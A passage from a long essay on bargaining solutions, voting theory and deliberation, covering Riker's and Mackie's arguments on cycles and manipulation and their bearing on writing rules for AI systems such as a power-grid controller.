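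Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In this example, each group gets 75% before the discovery and about 77% after, so both benefit. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that for two parties this is the only solution that satisfies their axioms, but with three or more the theorem needs further assumptions. The two solutions sometimes lead to different agreements, so the third step of the argument works only if we have a reason to prefer one set of axioms.

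A similar idea is central to *Morals by Agreement* (1986), by the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier argued that moral rules are constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept because everyone gains when everyone observes them. To divide the gains, he measured what each person gives up as a share of the most that person could have claimed, and chose the agreement that makes the largest such share as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

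Gauthier also put a moral limit on the disagreement point, which was that nobody may start from an advantage gained by making others worse off. If group 2 did well without an AI system only because it had been diverting power from the other groups, Gauthier would not let it count that power as something it already had. This comes close to the second and third steps of the argument, but Gauthier started from what self-interested people have reason to accept and did not rely on Riker's claim that votes lack meaning. He was also looking for principles of morality, which people might then use to judge both votes and bargains.

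### Bargaining formulas in ARIA's programme

A bargaining formula appeals to engineers because it turns the utilities of several parties into one number, which a machine learning system can be trained to maximise. In its thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA wanted researchers to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML", meaning formulas that could help to train systems that pursue several goals at once and come with safety guarantees. A diagram in the thesis lists social choice theory as the method for this part of the programme, so ARIA did not treat bargaining as an alternative to that field.

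In October 2024, ARIA called for proposals, offering two to six teams a share of £3.4 million from a programme budget of £59 million. It invited work on voting mechanisms and bargaining formulas under the heading "Quantitative bargaining solutions". One suggested project would combine several specifications, each listing states the system should reach and avoid, into a single score for the system's behaviour over time. Another would map the Pareto-optimal policies, those that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another, and find the one that a bargaining solution selects.

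The same call asked for tools to help representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks. It also invited work on societal risk curves, which engineers in nuclear power and aviation use to show how often accidents of a given severity occur. A bargaining formula has to take as given what each party wants and how much risk it would accept, and deliberation of this kind could help to establish both.

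ARIA has since changed the programme's focus, saying that frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. Its updated May 2026 thesis concentrates on tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software and designs, with cybersecurity as the main application. The programme now has two technical areas, tooling and applications, and ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Balancing an energy grid is still on its list of possible demonstrations.

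### Negotiated norms for AI

The closest argument about AI appears in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The paper challenges the central place of preferences in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values. Among other ideas, it rejects the view that AI systems should maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. Supporters of this view often rely on the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves obey the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the system goes along with any preference everyone shares. Then the system must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

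Nash's formula conflicts with this result. It ranks the lottery over the three grid rules above each rule on its own, but an agent that maximises expected utility never ranks a lottery above every one of its possible outcomes. An operator who followed Nash's formula would therefore not choose like a single rational agent. Buchanan and Tullock would not have objected, since they saw no reason to demand that kind of rationality from a group.

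Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give other reasons to reject adding up people's utilities. Comparing one person's utility with another's requires a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. Working out the best result for all of humanity would take an unrealistic amount of computation, and AI developers have no incentive to build a perfectly impartial planner. They propose that the people affected instead negotiate norms for each role AI systems play, much as drivers of all kinds follow one set of traffic rules.

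Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if negotiations fail, each party can often run its own AI system and lose only the benefits of cooperating. The grid's customers do not have this option, because they share one grid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system does serious harm to other people, but they hope the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

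Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ask for more than mutual benefit. They lean towards standards that developers can justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. A bargain that leaves everyone slightly better off than an unjust starting point would fail that test. They also call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, so their case for negotiation is not an argument against voting.

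### AI systems that imagine a bargain

Millions of customers cannot meet to negotiate every decision a grid controller makes. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems could estimate what the people affected would agree to. They use "contractualism" to mean basing a decision on an agreement that self-interested parties would freely join because each expects to do better than with its best alternative. One way they define the ideal agreement is as the one with the largest Nash product.

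Finding that agreement takes time and computing power, so the system would choose among less demanding approximations. It could bring real people together to negotiate, simulate a negotiation between models of them, or apply a rule that earlier negotiations produced. Levine and colleagues propose that the system pick the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the time and computing power it uses.

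This subtraction removes the main advantage of Nash's formula, which is that its ranking of options doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility. Suppose that following a rule gives a product of 50 with no deduction, while simulating a bargain gives 60 with a deduction of 15. The rule is better, by 50 to 45. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, the products become 500 and 600, and the simulated bargain is better, by 585 to 500, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A working version would have to measure people's gains and the system's deductions in a common unit, which is the kind of comparison that Nash's formula was supposed to avoid.

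Levine and colleagues tested the general idea on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The main test used 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one, a project assistant could rescue a product launch by opening a single work email in the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who cannot be reached and whose bonus and job depend on the launch. This is one of the 120 hard cases, where breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone, and the correct answer was always to break it. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker gains, and the correct answer was always to obey.

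The researchers gave each model one of four instructions at a time: simply answer, follow the obvious rules, simulate a bargain, or first decide whether a rule or a simulated bargain suited the case. Following rules took little computation and worked well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Simulating a bargain was almost always correct but used the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell between these two, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

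These results show that the models could follow a contractualist method when told to, but they are much weaker evidence that the method gives the right answers. Levine and colleagues defined the correct answer as the mutually beneficial one, and their bargaining instructions told the models to look for mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas. The models also answered only yes or no, and did not have to calculate a Nash product. Chloe never consented to anything, and the quality of a simulated bargain depends on how well the system guesses what an absent person would accept. Buchanan and Tullock instead took actual agreement as a sign that people expect to gain, partly because an economist cannot "read" other people's utility functions "from some position of omniscience", as they write in the chapter reproduced by Econlib.

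### What people call a good compromise

If Nash's formula is used to recommend rules, it matters whether the people who will live under those rules find its recommendations reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the formula with the sum of utilities in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They asked people in the United States to imagine a local health department choosing among three proposals that would affect three equal-sized groups differently, and to pick the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

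In one scenario, a proposal cuts the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one of three groups and by $101 for each of the other two. A second proposal cuts it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the second has by far the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, found 162 in which one proposal had the highest sum of benefits and another had the highest product, and tested 18 of those. Some respondents also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, or a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product. In each row of the table, the remaining answers went to the third proposal.

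| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

People who saw only the chart illustrating the sum preferred the product just as clearly, so the charts probably did not create the preference. But respondents found the task hard without a chart. When one proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, only 42% of those without a chart chose it, not far above the third expected from random guessing. The sample was also selective, since only 646 of 3,239 online workers passed the qualifying test.

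Moore and colleagues considered whether people simply dislike inequality. They compared the Nash product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for unequal benefits, and people preferred the product's choice wherever the two differed. But at two of the penalty levels, the penalised sum and the product gave the same choice in every test scenario. The data therefore do not show whether people were thinking about what the groups would agree to or balancing the total benefit against equality.

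The choice of formula may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. In three existing collections of moral judgments and dilemmas, the sum and the product disagreed in 0.7% to 1.5% of cases, though Moore and colleagues consider these figures rough. The two formulas also agree on the grid, where rule B has both the largest sum and the largest product.

The respondents judged as outsiders who would not have to live with the result, and no group in the scenarios could refuse a proposal and fall back on a disagreement point. Asking for the best "compromise" may have encouraged respondents to spread the benefits. The study also did not compare bargaining with voting. In the medical-cost example, two of the three groups would save $101 under the unequal proposal and only $51 under the equal one, so a majority vote would pick the unequal proposal. Moore and colleagues did not ask whether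 respondents would overrule that majority.

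## Mackie's reply that cycles and manipulation are rare or harmless

The case for bargaining starts from Riker's claim that votes do not reveal a popular will. Gerry Mackie, an American political theorist, attacked that claim in *Democracy Defended* (2003), a book of some 500 pages. He had entered graduate school in midlife, after helping to found and lead a forestry workers' cooperative movement. In the opening chapter, *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, he recalls that the models he encountered in graduate school bore no relation to the politics he had practised. He also recalls asking someone who knew China well about the student movement for democracy there. The person replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary and meaningless, so China needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

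Most defenders of democracy had responded to Riker by looking for democracy's value outside voting, for instance in public discussion, without disputing his account of voting. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, argues that this account is wrong. He claims that real preferences are similar enough to prevent most cycles, and that the usual voting methods mostly agree when applied to them. He also argues that Arrow's independence condition lacks a good justification, and that although any single vote might hide some manipulation, it does not follow that all votes might.

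### Accidental cycles in large electorates

According to Dowding, Riker thought cycles were the general form of politics because of theorems by Arrow, McKelvey and Schofield. Riker also relied on calculations that treated every ranking as equally likely. Under that assumption, cycles are fairly uncommon when there are only three options. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways between them, and 12 of these form a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is about 5.6%. The chance is about 8.8% with a very large number of voters, and it rises with more options.

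Mackie objects that it is unrealistic to assume every ranking is equally likely, and that no assumption is more favourable to cycles. He says the slightest departure from it makes cycles less likely as the electorate grows. If all rankings are equally likely, any two options tie on average, and chance decides which gets the majority. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, A's expected lead among a million voters is 20,000 votes. Chance typically moves the margin by about 1,000, so A is practically certain to win. In a committee of 25, the expected lead is only half a vote, and chance typically moves the margin by five.

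This shows that accidental cycles disappear in large electorates, but Mackie's general statement is too strong, because the opinions of the whole population can form a cycle. If a million customers divide evenly into the three groups on the grid, every majority in the cycle is two to one. Drawing more customers from that population makes the cycle more certain. So the question is whether real populations often divide in that way.

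Mackie thinks majority preferences rarely form cycles, because people live in the same world and have similar basic needs, so their rankings should be similar, especially on matters of common concern such as peace and prosperity. In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues looked for cycles in mass electorates, using a statistical model to estimate which options majorities preferred. Ingham reports that they examined several sets of real-world preferences and found no conclusive evidence of a cycle in any of them. This does not prove that there were no cycles, but it is evidence against Riker, because the search should have found some if cycles were almost universal. However, polls from the 2009 Romanian election pointed strongly to a cycle.

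Mackie also repeats a worry from Regenwetter and colleagues that legislators may, by chance, rank the options differently from the voters they represent, and that this may distort decisions more than cycles do. A small panel of customers writing a safety specification would run the same risk.

### Do the usual voting methods agree?

Riker's argument that different voting methods pick different winners relied partly on constructed examples. Mackie replies in *Is Democracy Impossible?* that real-world individual rankings are at least mildly correlated, and that reasonable methods then tend to pick the same outcome. He later cited a second study by Regenwetter and colleagues, *The Unexpected Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, as further support.

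Mackie accepts that respectable voting methods sometimes pick different winners. In one of his examples, 51 voters rank the options A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 14 rank them C, B, A. Option A beats each rival by 51 votes to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner, although 49 voters put it last. The Borda count picks B, which every voter ranks first or second, with 135 points to 102 for A and 63 for C.

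Neither result seems absurd to Mackie. He thinks a voting method should weigh everyone's view equally and pick something near the centre of opinion, and that several methods do both tolerably well. He therefore concedes part of Riker's strong claim, since accepting several methods leaves no single correct summary of what people want. But the concession matters little if the defensible summaries lie close together, because Riker needed them to be far apart.

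A cycle does not always leave the options equally well supported, either. Mackie imagines 99 voters choosing among X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 49 | Z, X, Y |
| 49 | Y, Z, X |

Suppose X beats Y by 50 to 49, Y beats Z by 50 to 49, and Z beats X by 98 to 1. An agenda setter could get X adopted, but hardly anyone would say X reflects these preferences as well as Z does. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51. So Riker is wrong to infer that cyclic preferences never support one option more than another. His inference does hold for the grid's rankings, where every majority is two to one and the Borda count is a three-way tie. Mackie would also call that case a tie, and he would accept any rule that breaks it without favouring a particular group.

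### The election of 1860

Riker's most ambitious historical example was the American presidential election of 1860. In his account, northern Whigs had long sought an issue that would split the dominant Democratic Party, and slavery finally split it. Four major candidates ran, and Abraham Lincoln won with 40% of the popular vote.

Riker estimated how the whole electorate would have ranked the four candidates in 1860. Mackie reports in *Unmanipulating the manipulation: the election of Lincoln* that these estimates produced a cycle among the top three candidates and different winners under different voting methods. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008) names the three as Lincoln, Stephen Douglas and John Bell. If Riker was right, the voters' preferences did not single out a winner in the election that preceded the Civil War.

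Mackie re-examined the parties and their supporters and reached a different result in *Antebellum politics concluded*. Douglas wins in pairwise comparisons, under the Borda count, in a runoff between the two leading candidates, and under approval voting when each voter approves two candidates. He also wins under negative plurality, in which each person votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. All of these methods except negative plurality produce the same full ranking: Douglas, Lincoln, Bell, Breckinridge.

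Mackie gives two reasons why Lincoln won anyway. Plurality voting did not count the preference for Douglas over Lincoln among people whose first choice was someone else. The electoral college then turned Douglas's second place in the popular vote into last place. Mackie sees no reason why a defender of democracy should have to defend this system, whose designers meant to restrain majorities.

Nobody cast a ranked ballot in 1860, so Riker and Mackie both relied on estimates, and a historian with other estimates might find another winner. But Riker's argument needs a cycle, and whether there was one depends on contestable guesses about voters' second and third choices. If Mackie's guesses are better, one candidate would have beaten each of the others head-to-head, and the voting method failed to pick him. That is a strong argument against plurality voting with four candidates, but it doesn't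 show that there was no popular will to find.

### The Powell amendment and the Wilmot Proviso

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for building schools. An amendment named after the New York congressman Adam Clayton Powell would have denied the money to areas that segregated black and white pupils. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker inferred that a majority had wanted school aid and that the amendment had blocked it.

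Riker offered two versions of how this happened, and *Assuming irrational actors*, another chapter of *Democracy Defended*, examines both. The earlier version allows two possibilities. One is a genuine cycle among the original bill, the amended bill and no bill, which would require some opponents of school aid to have sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original. The other is that they disliked the amended bill at least as much as the original but voted for the amendment because they expected it to make the whole bill fail.

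The second possibility leaves unexplained why members who wanted both school aid and desegregation did not save the aid by voting against the amendment. In his later version Riker dropped the cycle and explained that these members could not do this, because their constituents would have punished a vote that looked like support for segregation. Mackie found that the same issues came to a vote again in 1957, and that the members who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 now did so. If irrational constituents had made such a vote impossible in 1956, it should have been impossible in 1957 too.

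Riker's account of the Wilmot Proviso fares worse. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for money to help acquire the northern half of Mexico, and northern Democrats proposed an amendment to ban slavery in any land acquired. Riker claimed that the House's preferences formed a cycle among funding without the ban, funding with the ban, and no funding. Mackie argues in *Unmanipulating the manipulation: the Wilmot Proviso* that Riker misread a vote in the Congressional record, and that correcting the error removes the cycle. He attributes the funding's initial failure to mischief and blunders in the House.

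Mackie did the same with every other serious example he could find, and concluded that almost all were mistaken and none was troubling. Dowding, who disagrees with much of the book's theory, calls this historical work its finest part. He reports the critics' complaint that Riker's school had found only a dozen or so cases of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics.

Dowding also points to a case that Mackie left out because he found it distasteful, which Dowding rightly considers a poor reason. In 1978 the economists Charles Plott and Michael Levine described how they had manipulated a flying club's decision about which aircraft to buy. This is a clear example of successful agenda control. It worked because the agenda setters knew things the other members did not, and legislators who have worked together for years are harder to fool.

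Legislators also do not always defend themselves successfully. In theory, an amendment designed to kill a bill should fail, because the bill's supporters can foresee its effect and vote against it. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) examines how some succeed because political constraints keep members from voting strategically, and adds two cases from the years after the Civil War. So the 1957 vote that Mackie cites refutes Riker's explanation of one defeat, but not the general idea that a member may be unable to vote strategically.

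### What we can know from votes

Riker argued that even honest voting results are meaningless because nobody can tell them from manipulated ones. Mackie replies that although any one result might be manipulated, this doesn't mean that all of them might be. Similarly, any banknote in your wallet might be a forgery good enough to deceive you, but it doesn't follow that every banknote in the country might be.

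Riker's position also has an internal difficulty. Someone manipulating an agenda must know roughly how the voters rank the options, and if an agenda setter can find that out, so can a historian or a pollster. Strategic voters also often explain themselves. In the debates on the Powell amendment and the Wilmot Proviso, members openly said that they were voting strategically.

Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes reasoned fallaciously here, but he defends a much narrower claim than the one Riker's book is famous for. Riker took the popular will to depend on people's rankings of every possible state of society, and a ballot lists only a few. Most people would prefer some candidate who is not standing, so in a sense nearly everybody votes tactically. Dowding concludes that votes do not reveal what people want out of everything possible. This is true, but a vote among rules A, B and C could still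 show which of them the customers prefer.

### Is Arrow's independence worth keeping?

Mackie's preferred ideal, the Borda count, violates Arrow's independence condition, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Mackie thinks nobody would find this condition compelling unless a theorist recommended it. He cites experiments by Davies, Shah and colleagues, reported in *Intuitive Preference Aggregation* (2006). The researchers showed people a series of voters' rankings and asked which option the group should choose, without mentioning any voting method. Almost all the participants gave answers that violated the condition.

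The participants also violated contraction consistency, the condition that the choice between two options should not change when a third drops out. Nash's independence axiom places a similar condition on bargains. Anyone who defends voting by using these answers to dismiss Arrow's condition also has a reason to doubt the axiom behind Nash's formula.

Dowding defends independence by extending an example of Mackie's. A caterer will serve only one drink at a reception. Five guests from the business school prefer beer to coffee, and four from another school prefer coffee to beer, so a majority always prefers beer. The four might be lawyers, whose second choice is beer, or theologians, who don't drink alcohol and rank beer last among the six drinks on offer. The Borda count's result depends on this difference, and coffee wins if the four are theologians, which Mackie considers sensible.

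Dowding then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school prefers all four to coffee, and the theologians like them even less than beer.

| Guests and list | Beer | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Business and law, six drinks | 41 | 40 |
| Business and theology, six drinks | 25 | 40 |
| Business and theology, ten drinks | 61 | 56 |
| The same, but the theologians falsely rank beer last | 45 | 56 |

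Beer wins again on the longer list, although the theologians still cannot drink it. The Borda count was only counting the drinks listed between coffee and beer, even when it seemed to measure how strongly the theologians objected. An organiser who wants alcohol can exploit this by adding drinks to the list, and the theologians can respond by misreporting their ranking.

This is a good reason not to treat a Borda winner as the popular will, and it matters for a vote about AI rules, where somebody must decide how many variants of each rule to list. But it doesn't save Riker's argument, because a method can be open to padding and still give a fair picture of opinion when the list is reasonable. Dowding himself thinks the theologians need a right to a drink they can accept, because no method that gives voters equal weight will protect them reliably.

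### Strategic voters and the uncovered set

Riker thought strategic voting helped make results arbitrary, but Mackie calls it a boon. His argument relies on the uncovered set, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 as a guide to the outcomes strategic voters would reach.

Option A covers option D if a majority prefers A to D and every option that beats A also beats D. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. It never includes an option that everyone likes less than some alternative. If everyone prefers A to D, any majority that prefers a third option to A must also prefer that option to D, so A covers D.

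That rules out the worst results in Riker's argument. Rule D was the clumsy version of A that an operator could get adopted by putting A against C, the winner against B, and the survivor against D. If the groups look ahead, they can see that B would lose to D in the last vote, so choosing B in the second vote means getting D. All three groups prefer A to D, so they would keep A if it reached the second vote. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to D, so they would keep C if it got there instead. The first vote therefore decides whether A or C is adopted, and C wins, so the operator can't get D adopted this way.

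The expensive grid budget that three short-sighted majority votes could reach is also outside the uncovered set, because all three groups liked it less than the compromise they started from. But rules A, B and C are all uncovered, so the concept excludes nothing from the original list. It helps most when there are many options and many voters hold views near the centre. Mackie reports that if voters' ideal points are bunched around the middle of each dimension, the uncovered set starts to shrink once there are more than about nine voters. With 435 voters, the size of the House of Representatives, it is practically a single point.

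Two studies by William Bianco and colleagues tested the idea. In 2004 they found a way to estimate the uncovered set for voters with Euclidean preferences in two dimensions. They applied it to the House, inferring members' ideal points from their voting records. In the Congresses of 1989–90 and 1999–2000, the uncovered set was a fairly small region at or near the centre, and Mackie considers the set an adequate predictor of recent legislation.

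In 2006 Bianco, Lynch and colleagues reexamined the results of earlier laboratory experiments on committees. The experimenters had assigned each participant an ideal point on a plane and paid them more the closer the majority's decision was to that point. The decisions had clustered around the middle, and no theory had consistently explained why. The uncovered set correctly predicted 93% of the decisions.

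That figure needs some care, because outcomes can easily fall inside a large region. In some of the experiments the ideal points lay roughly on a circle with none in the middle, which made the uncovered set quite large. The decisions also fell nearer the centre of the set than its edges, which the concept of an uncovered set does not explain. Even so, the results count against the view that majority voting will wander across the whole space of policies.

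Mackie also rejects a more cheerful view of cycles. Miller had suggested, much as Buchanan had, that cycles make democracy stable because today's losers can hope to win on the same issue tomorrow. Mackie replies that if majorities can move policy anywhere, results are arbitrary and most people will resent them. If policy stays near the centre, an extreme minority has almost no chance of getting what it wants. Majorities can still change without any cycle. If five voters sit at the four corners and the centre of a square, the central voter can form six different majorities with two of the others, and each majority would choose the centre.

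How well strategic voters can protect themselves also depends on the procedure. The grid's customers defeat the operator's trick because they know the whole agenda in advance. Ali and colleagues proved that a setter that chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote can often get its favourite outcome, even when voters are far-sighted. That outcome need not lie near the centre.

### Stable decisions without a majority's favourite

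In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie wrote that experiments with laboratory committees falsified the spatial theorems' prediction that majority preferences nearly always cycle when policies have several dimensions. Ingham shows that this is a mistake, because the theorems are about static cycles, in people's preferences, and the experiments only showed an absence of dynamic cycles, in a group's decisions.

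The experimenters wanted to learn how committees behave when no proposal can beat every other, so they chose ideal points that created this situation. When such a committee settled on a decision, some majority of its members would still have been paid more under a different one. The committee's stability therefore does not show that there was no cycle.

The 93% figure therefore supports the claim that cycles are often harmless, but it is not evidence on whether they are rare. In his later essay, Mackie relies more on harmlessness. He accepts that majorities may prefer another policy to the chosen one, but argues that the two will be similar, so little is at stake.

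Ingham adds that evidence about elections cannot show how common cycles are in other kinds of decision. Researchers can ask people to rank four candidates, but a budget can be divided in infinitely many ways, and no survey can cover them all. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the shape of preferences, and the assumption then determines the answer. If they assume that people like compromises, for example, a Condorcet winner must exist when the options lie on one line and almost never exists when they vary in two or more ways. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that their results covered only finite lists of options.

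Dividing money is the hardest case for Mackie. Suppose the AI controller saves £30 million a year and the three groups vote on how to share it. An equal split of £10 million each loses to a split that gives groups 1 and 2 £15 million each. That split loses to one that gives group 1 nothing, group 2 £16 million and group 3 £14 million. Any division can lose in this way, and the winning divisions may differ greatly. Mackie acknowledges that the uncovered set is then about as large as the whole spread of ideal points. He observes that some legislatures still settle such questions stably by giving everyone a share, perhaps out of concern for fairness. If so, the result depends on that concern, and majority preferences alone would not have determined it.

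### Cycles that never reach a vote

In *Public Choice Defended* (2005), the law professor Saul Levmore grants for the sake of argument that Mackie is right about every vote in the history of Congress, but still thinks that "congressional history is a terrible place to look for evidence of cycling". Two disciplined parties limit the number of serious proposals. Members vote on two alternatives at a time, cannot normally bring back a defeated proposal, and can usually ask to split a complicated question into parts. These rules may suppress cycles that would otherwise appear. Levmore gives no count, but his intuition is that cycles are more common where such rules are absent, as in a crowded presidential primary or a class voting on the date of an extra lecture.

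Levmore also doubts that a Condorcet winner would survive if opponents could keep adding options. If a majority wants to give Egypt $1 billion in aid, its opponents can propose the same sum on condition that Egypt spends it in the United States, then $1.2 billion, and so on until the majority splits. Mackie would regard a cycle between $1 billion and $1.2 billion as trivial. Levmore answers that the extra $200 million matters a great deal to anyone whose project goes unfunded because of it.

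Levmore still thinks voting is worthwhile despite these problems. Even when preferences cycle, the procedure that legislatures commonly use will not choose an option that loses to every other in a two-way vote, though a dictator might. Levmore thinks a method achieves a good deal if it narrows thousands of possibilities to a few with majority support, even if the agenda decides among those few. Plurality voting, by contrast, can choose an option that loses every two-way vote. If 40 voters rank the options A, B, C, another 35 rank them C, B, A and 25 rank them B, C, A, then A wins a plurality vote, although 60 of the 100 would rather have either of the others.

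How much of Riker's argument applies to AI rules therefore depends on who votes and what they vote on. If millions of customers rank a short list of named rules, accidental cycles are very unlikely, a pollster can check for cycles that aren't accidental, and hardly anyone will have the information or influence to manipulate the result. Mackie's criticism refutes Riker's claim that we can learn nothing from such a vote about what people want.

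The board that writes the specification is in a different position because it has few members and must fix several quantities at once, such as spending on reliability, spending on emissions and the acceptable risk of a blackout. An engineer or an operator probably drafts the options and understands them better than the members do, as Plott and Levine did at the flying club. Majority preferences on such a board may well cycle, and its decision may depend heavily on who drafted the proposals. Far-sighted members and a well-designed procedure can keep the decision near the middle of the members' opinions, but the board would still be wrong to present the exact numbers as the majority's will.

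## Dryzek and List's reply that deliberation makes voting meaningful

Mackie defends votes as people already cast them, while the political theorist John Dryzek and the philosopher Christian List ask what should happen before a vote. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003), they accept the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, but look for conditions under which voting can still give meaningful results. They argue that deliberation can promote those conditions, because people who talk first might vote more honestly, disagree less widely, agree on what the dispute is about, or find new options. Dryzek and List conclude that social choice theory shows that democracy needs deliberation, not that democracy is impossible.

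The British political theorist David Miller had made a similar case a decade earlier. Miller (1992) contrasted two views of democracy, one that adds up people's existing preferences and one in which open discussion leads to an agreed judgement. He argued that the second is less vulnerable to arbitrary voting rules and strategic voting, because discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked and people who deliberate may be able to choose different voting rules for different kinds of issue.

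List defines deliberation modestly, as a procedure designed to promote substantive, balanced and civil discussion, after which people still vote. Some supporters of deliberation hoped that rational discussion would produce unanimity and so make voting unnecessary, but List considers this unrealistic.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that it work for any combination of rankings. Riker accepted this and wrote that discussion might give voters a common view of the issue, but he expected that to happen only on "issues of minor importance".

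List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, explains how people could reach this point while still disagreeing about what to do. They first identify a single dimension that the dispute is about, then agree where each option lies on it, and finally each form single-peaked preferences along it. List calls the result agreement at a meta-level, as opposed to agreement on substance.

Suppose that on the grid rule A keeps gas plants running around the clock as a reserve, rule B uses whichever plants are cheapest, and rule C avoids gas whenever possible. Group 3 ranks the rules C, A, B. It cares most about emissions, but it puts A above B because it also values a reliable supply and doesn't know how much gas A burns. In discussion, the groups come to see gas use as the real issue, which places the rules on a line with A at one end, B in the middle and C at the other end. Group 3's ranking does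 not fit this line, because it puts A, the end farthest from its favourite, ahead of B. Once group 3 changes its ranking to C, B, A, groups 2 and 3 prefer B to A, and groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C. B is now a Condorcet winner, although every group keeps its original favourite.

A different discussion could have produced a different winner. Starting from the original cycle, the groups could adopt any of three lines, and each would require only one group to change its ranking.

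| Rule in the middle of the line | Group that changes | New ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Group 2 | B, A, C | A |
| B | Group 3 | C, B, A | B |
| C | Group 1 | A, C, B | C |

The rule in the middle always wins, so anyone who can steer the groups towards a particular line can choose the rule. Agenda control could therefore return through whoever writes the briefing papers. Facts limit this power, since an honest author cannot write that A burns less gas than B if it burns more. But the author could still encourage people to think about blackouts instead of gas. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue that agreement on such a line can coexist with disagreement about values and preferences, but they warn that the content of the agreement and the way people reach it need close attention.

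### Reasons to vote honestly

Discussion may discourage voters from misreporting their preferences, even when they could gain by it. Someone who has argued for rule B in front of the other groups may be embarrassed to vote for rule A, at least if the vote is public. But discussion also reveals how the other groups rank the rules, which is what a strategic voter needs to know, so it could make voting more or less honest overall.

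Single-peaked preferences can remove the reason to lie, whether or not lying is embarrassing. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that people with such preferences gain nothing by lying under methods that pick the median. Suppose each group names its favourite rule on the line from A to C, and the operator adopts the middle one. The groups name A, B and C, so B wins. Group 3 would rather have C, but naming B would still produce B, and naming A would produce A, its last choice.

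This protection depends on the ballot. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, mention work by Penn, Patty and Gailmard which finds that voters can sometimes manipulate the result if they can act as if their preferences did not fit the line. Suppose the operator puts A against B and then the winner against C. Group 3 could vote for A in the first round, as it would have done before the discussion. A would then beat B and lose to C, group 3's favourite. Group 1, which prefers B to C, could prevent this by voting for B in the first round.

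Discussion can also help people who want the same thing but have different information. List describes Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of a jury, in which each of twelve jurors has a private clue that is 70% likely to be right. They all want to convict only if the defendant is more than 99% likely to be guilty, and conviction requires a unanimous vote. One juror's vote therefore matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are following their clues, and guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, the defendant is about 99.98% likely to be guilty even if the twelfth clue suggests innocence. The twelfth juror should therefore ignore that clue and vote to convict. But if every juror reasons this way, the verdict contains no information. Talking first would let them combine their clues, and none would have a reason to lie. The grid's customers have conflicting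 aims, so they can't rely on honest discussion to the same extent.

People may also misstate their views during the discussion itself. In 2011 List proved a theorem about discussion, treated as a function that turns people's initial rankings into new ones. He imposed five conditions:

- The function works for any initial rankings.
- The new rankings are coherent.
- Discussion does not destroy unanimous agreement.
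- People do not always ignore their own earlier views.
- The new rankings of two options depend only on how people ranked those two before.

With more than two options, only one function meets all five conditions, and under it nobody ever changes their mind. The last condition protects against people misstating their preferences strategically. List considers it too restrictive, because learning what others think of a third option may reasonably change how someone compares the first two. But a discussion that allows this may give people a reason to misrepresent their preferences.

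### New options and separate votes

Discussion can also change the options people vote on. Suppose each group tells an engineer what it fears, and the engineer designs rule E, which uses batteries and gives every group a utility of 8. E beats each existing rule by two groups to one, so it is a Condorcet winner even if nobody changes their mind about A, B and C. But a new option can also break up a winning majority, as in Riker's heresthetics.

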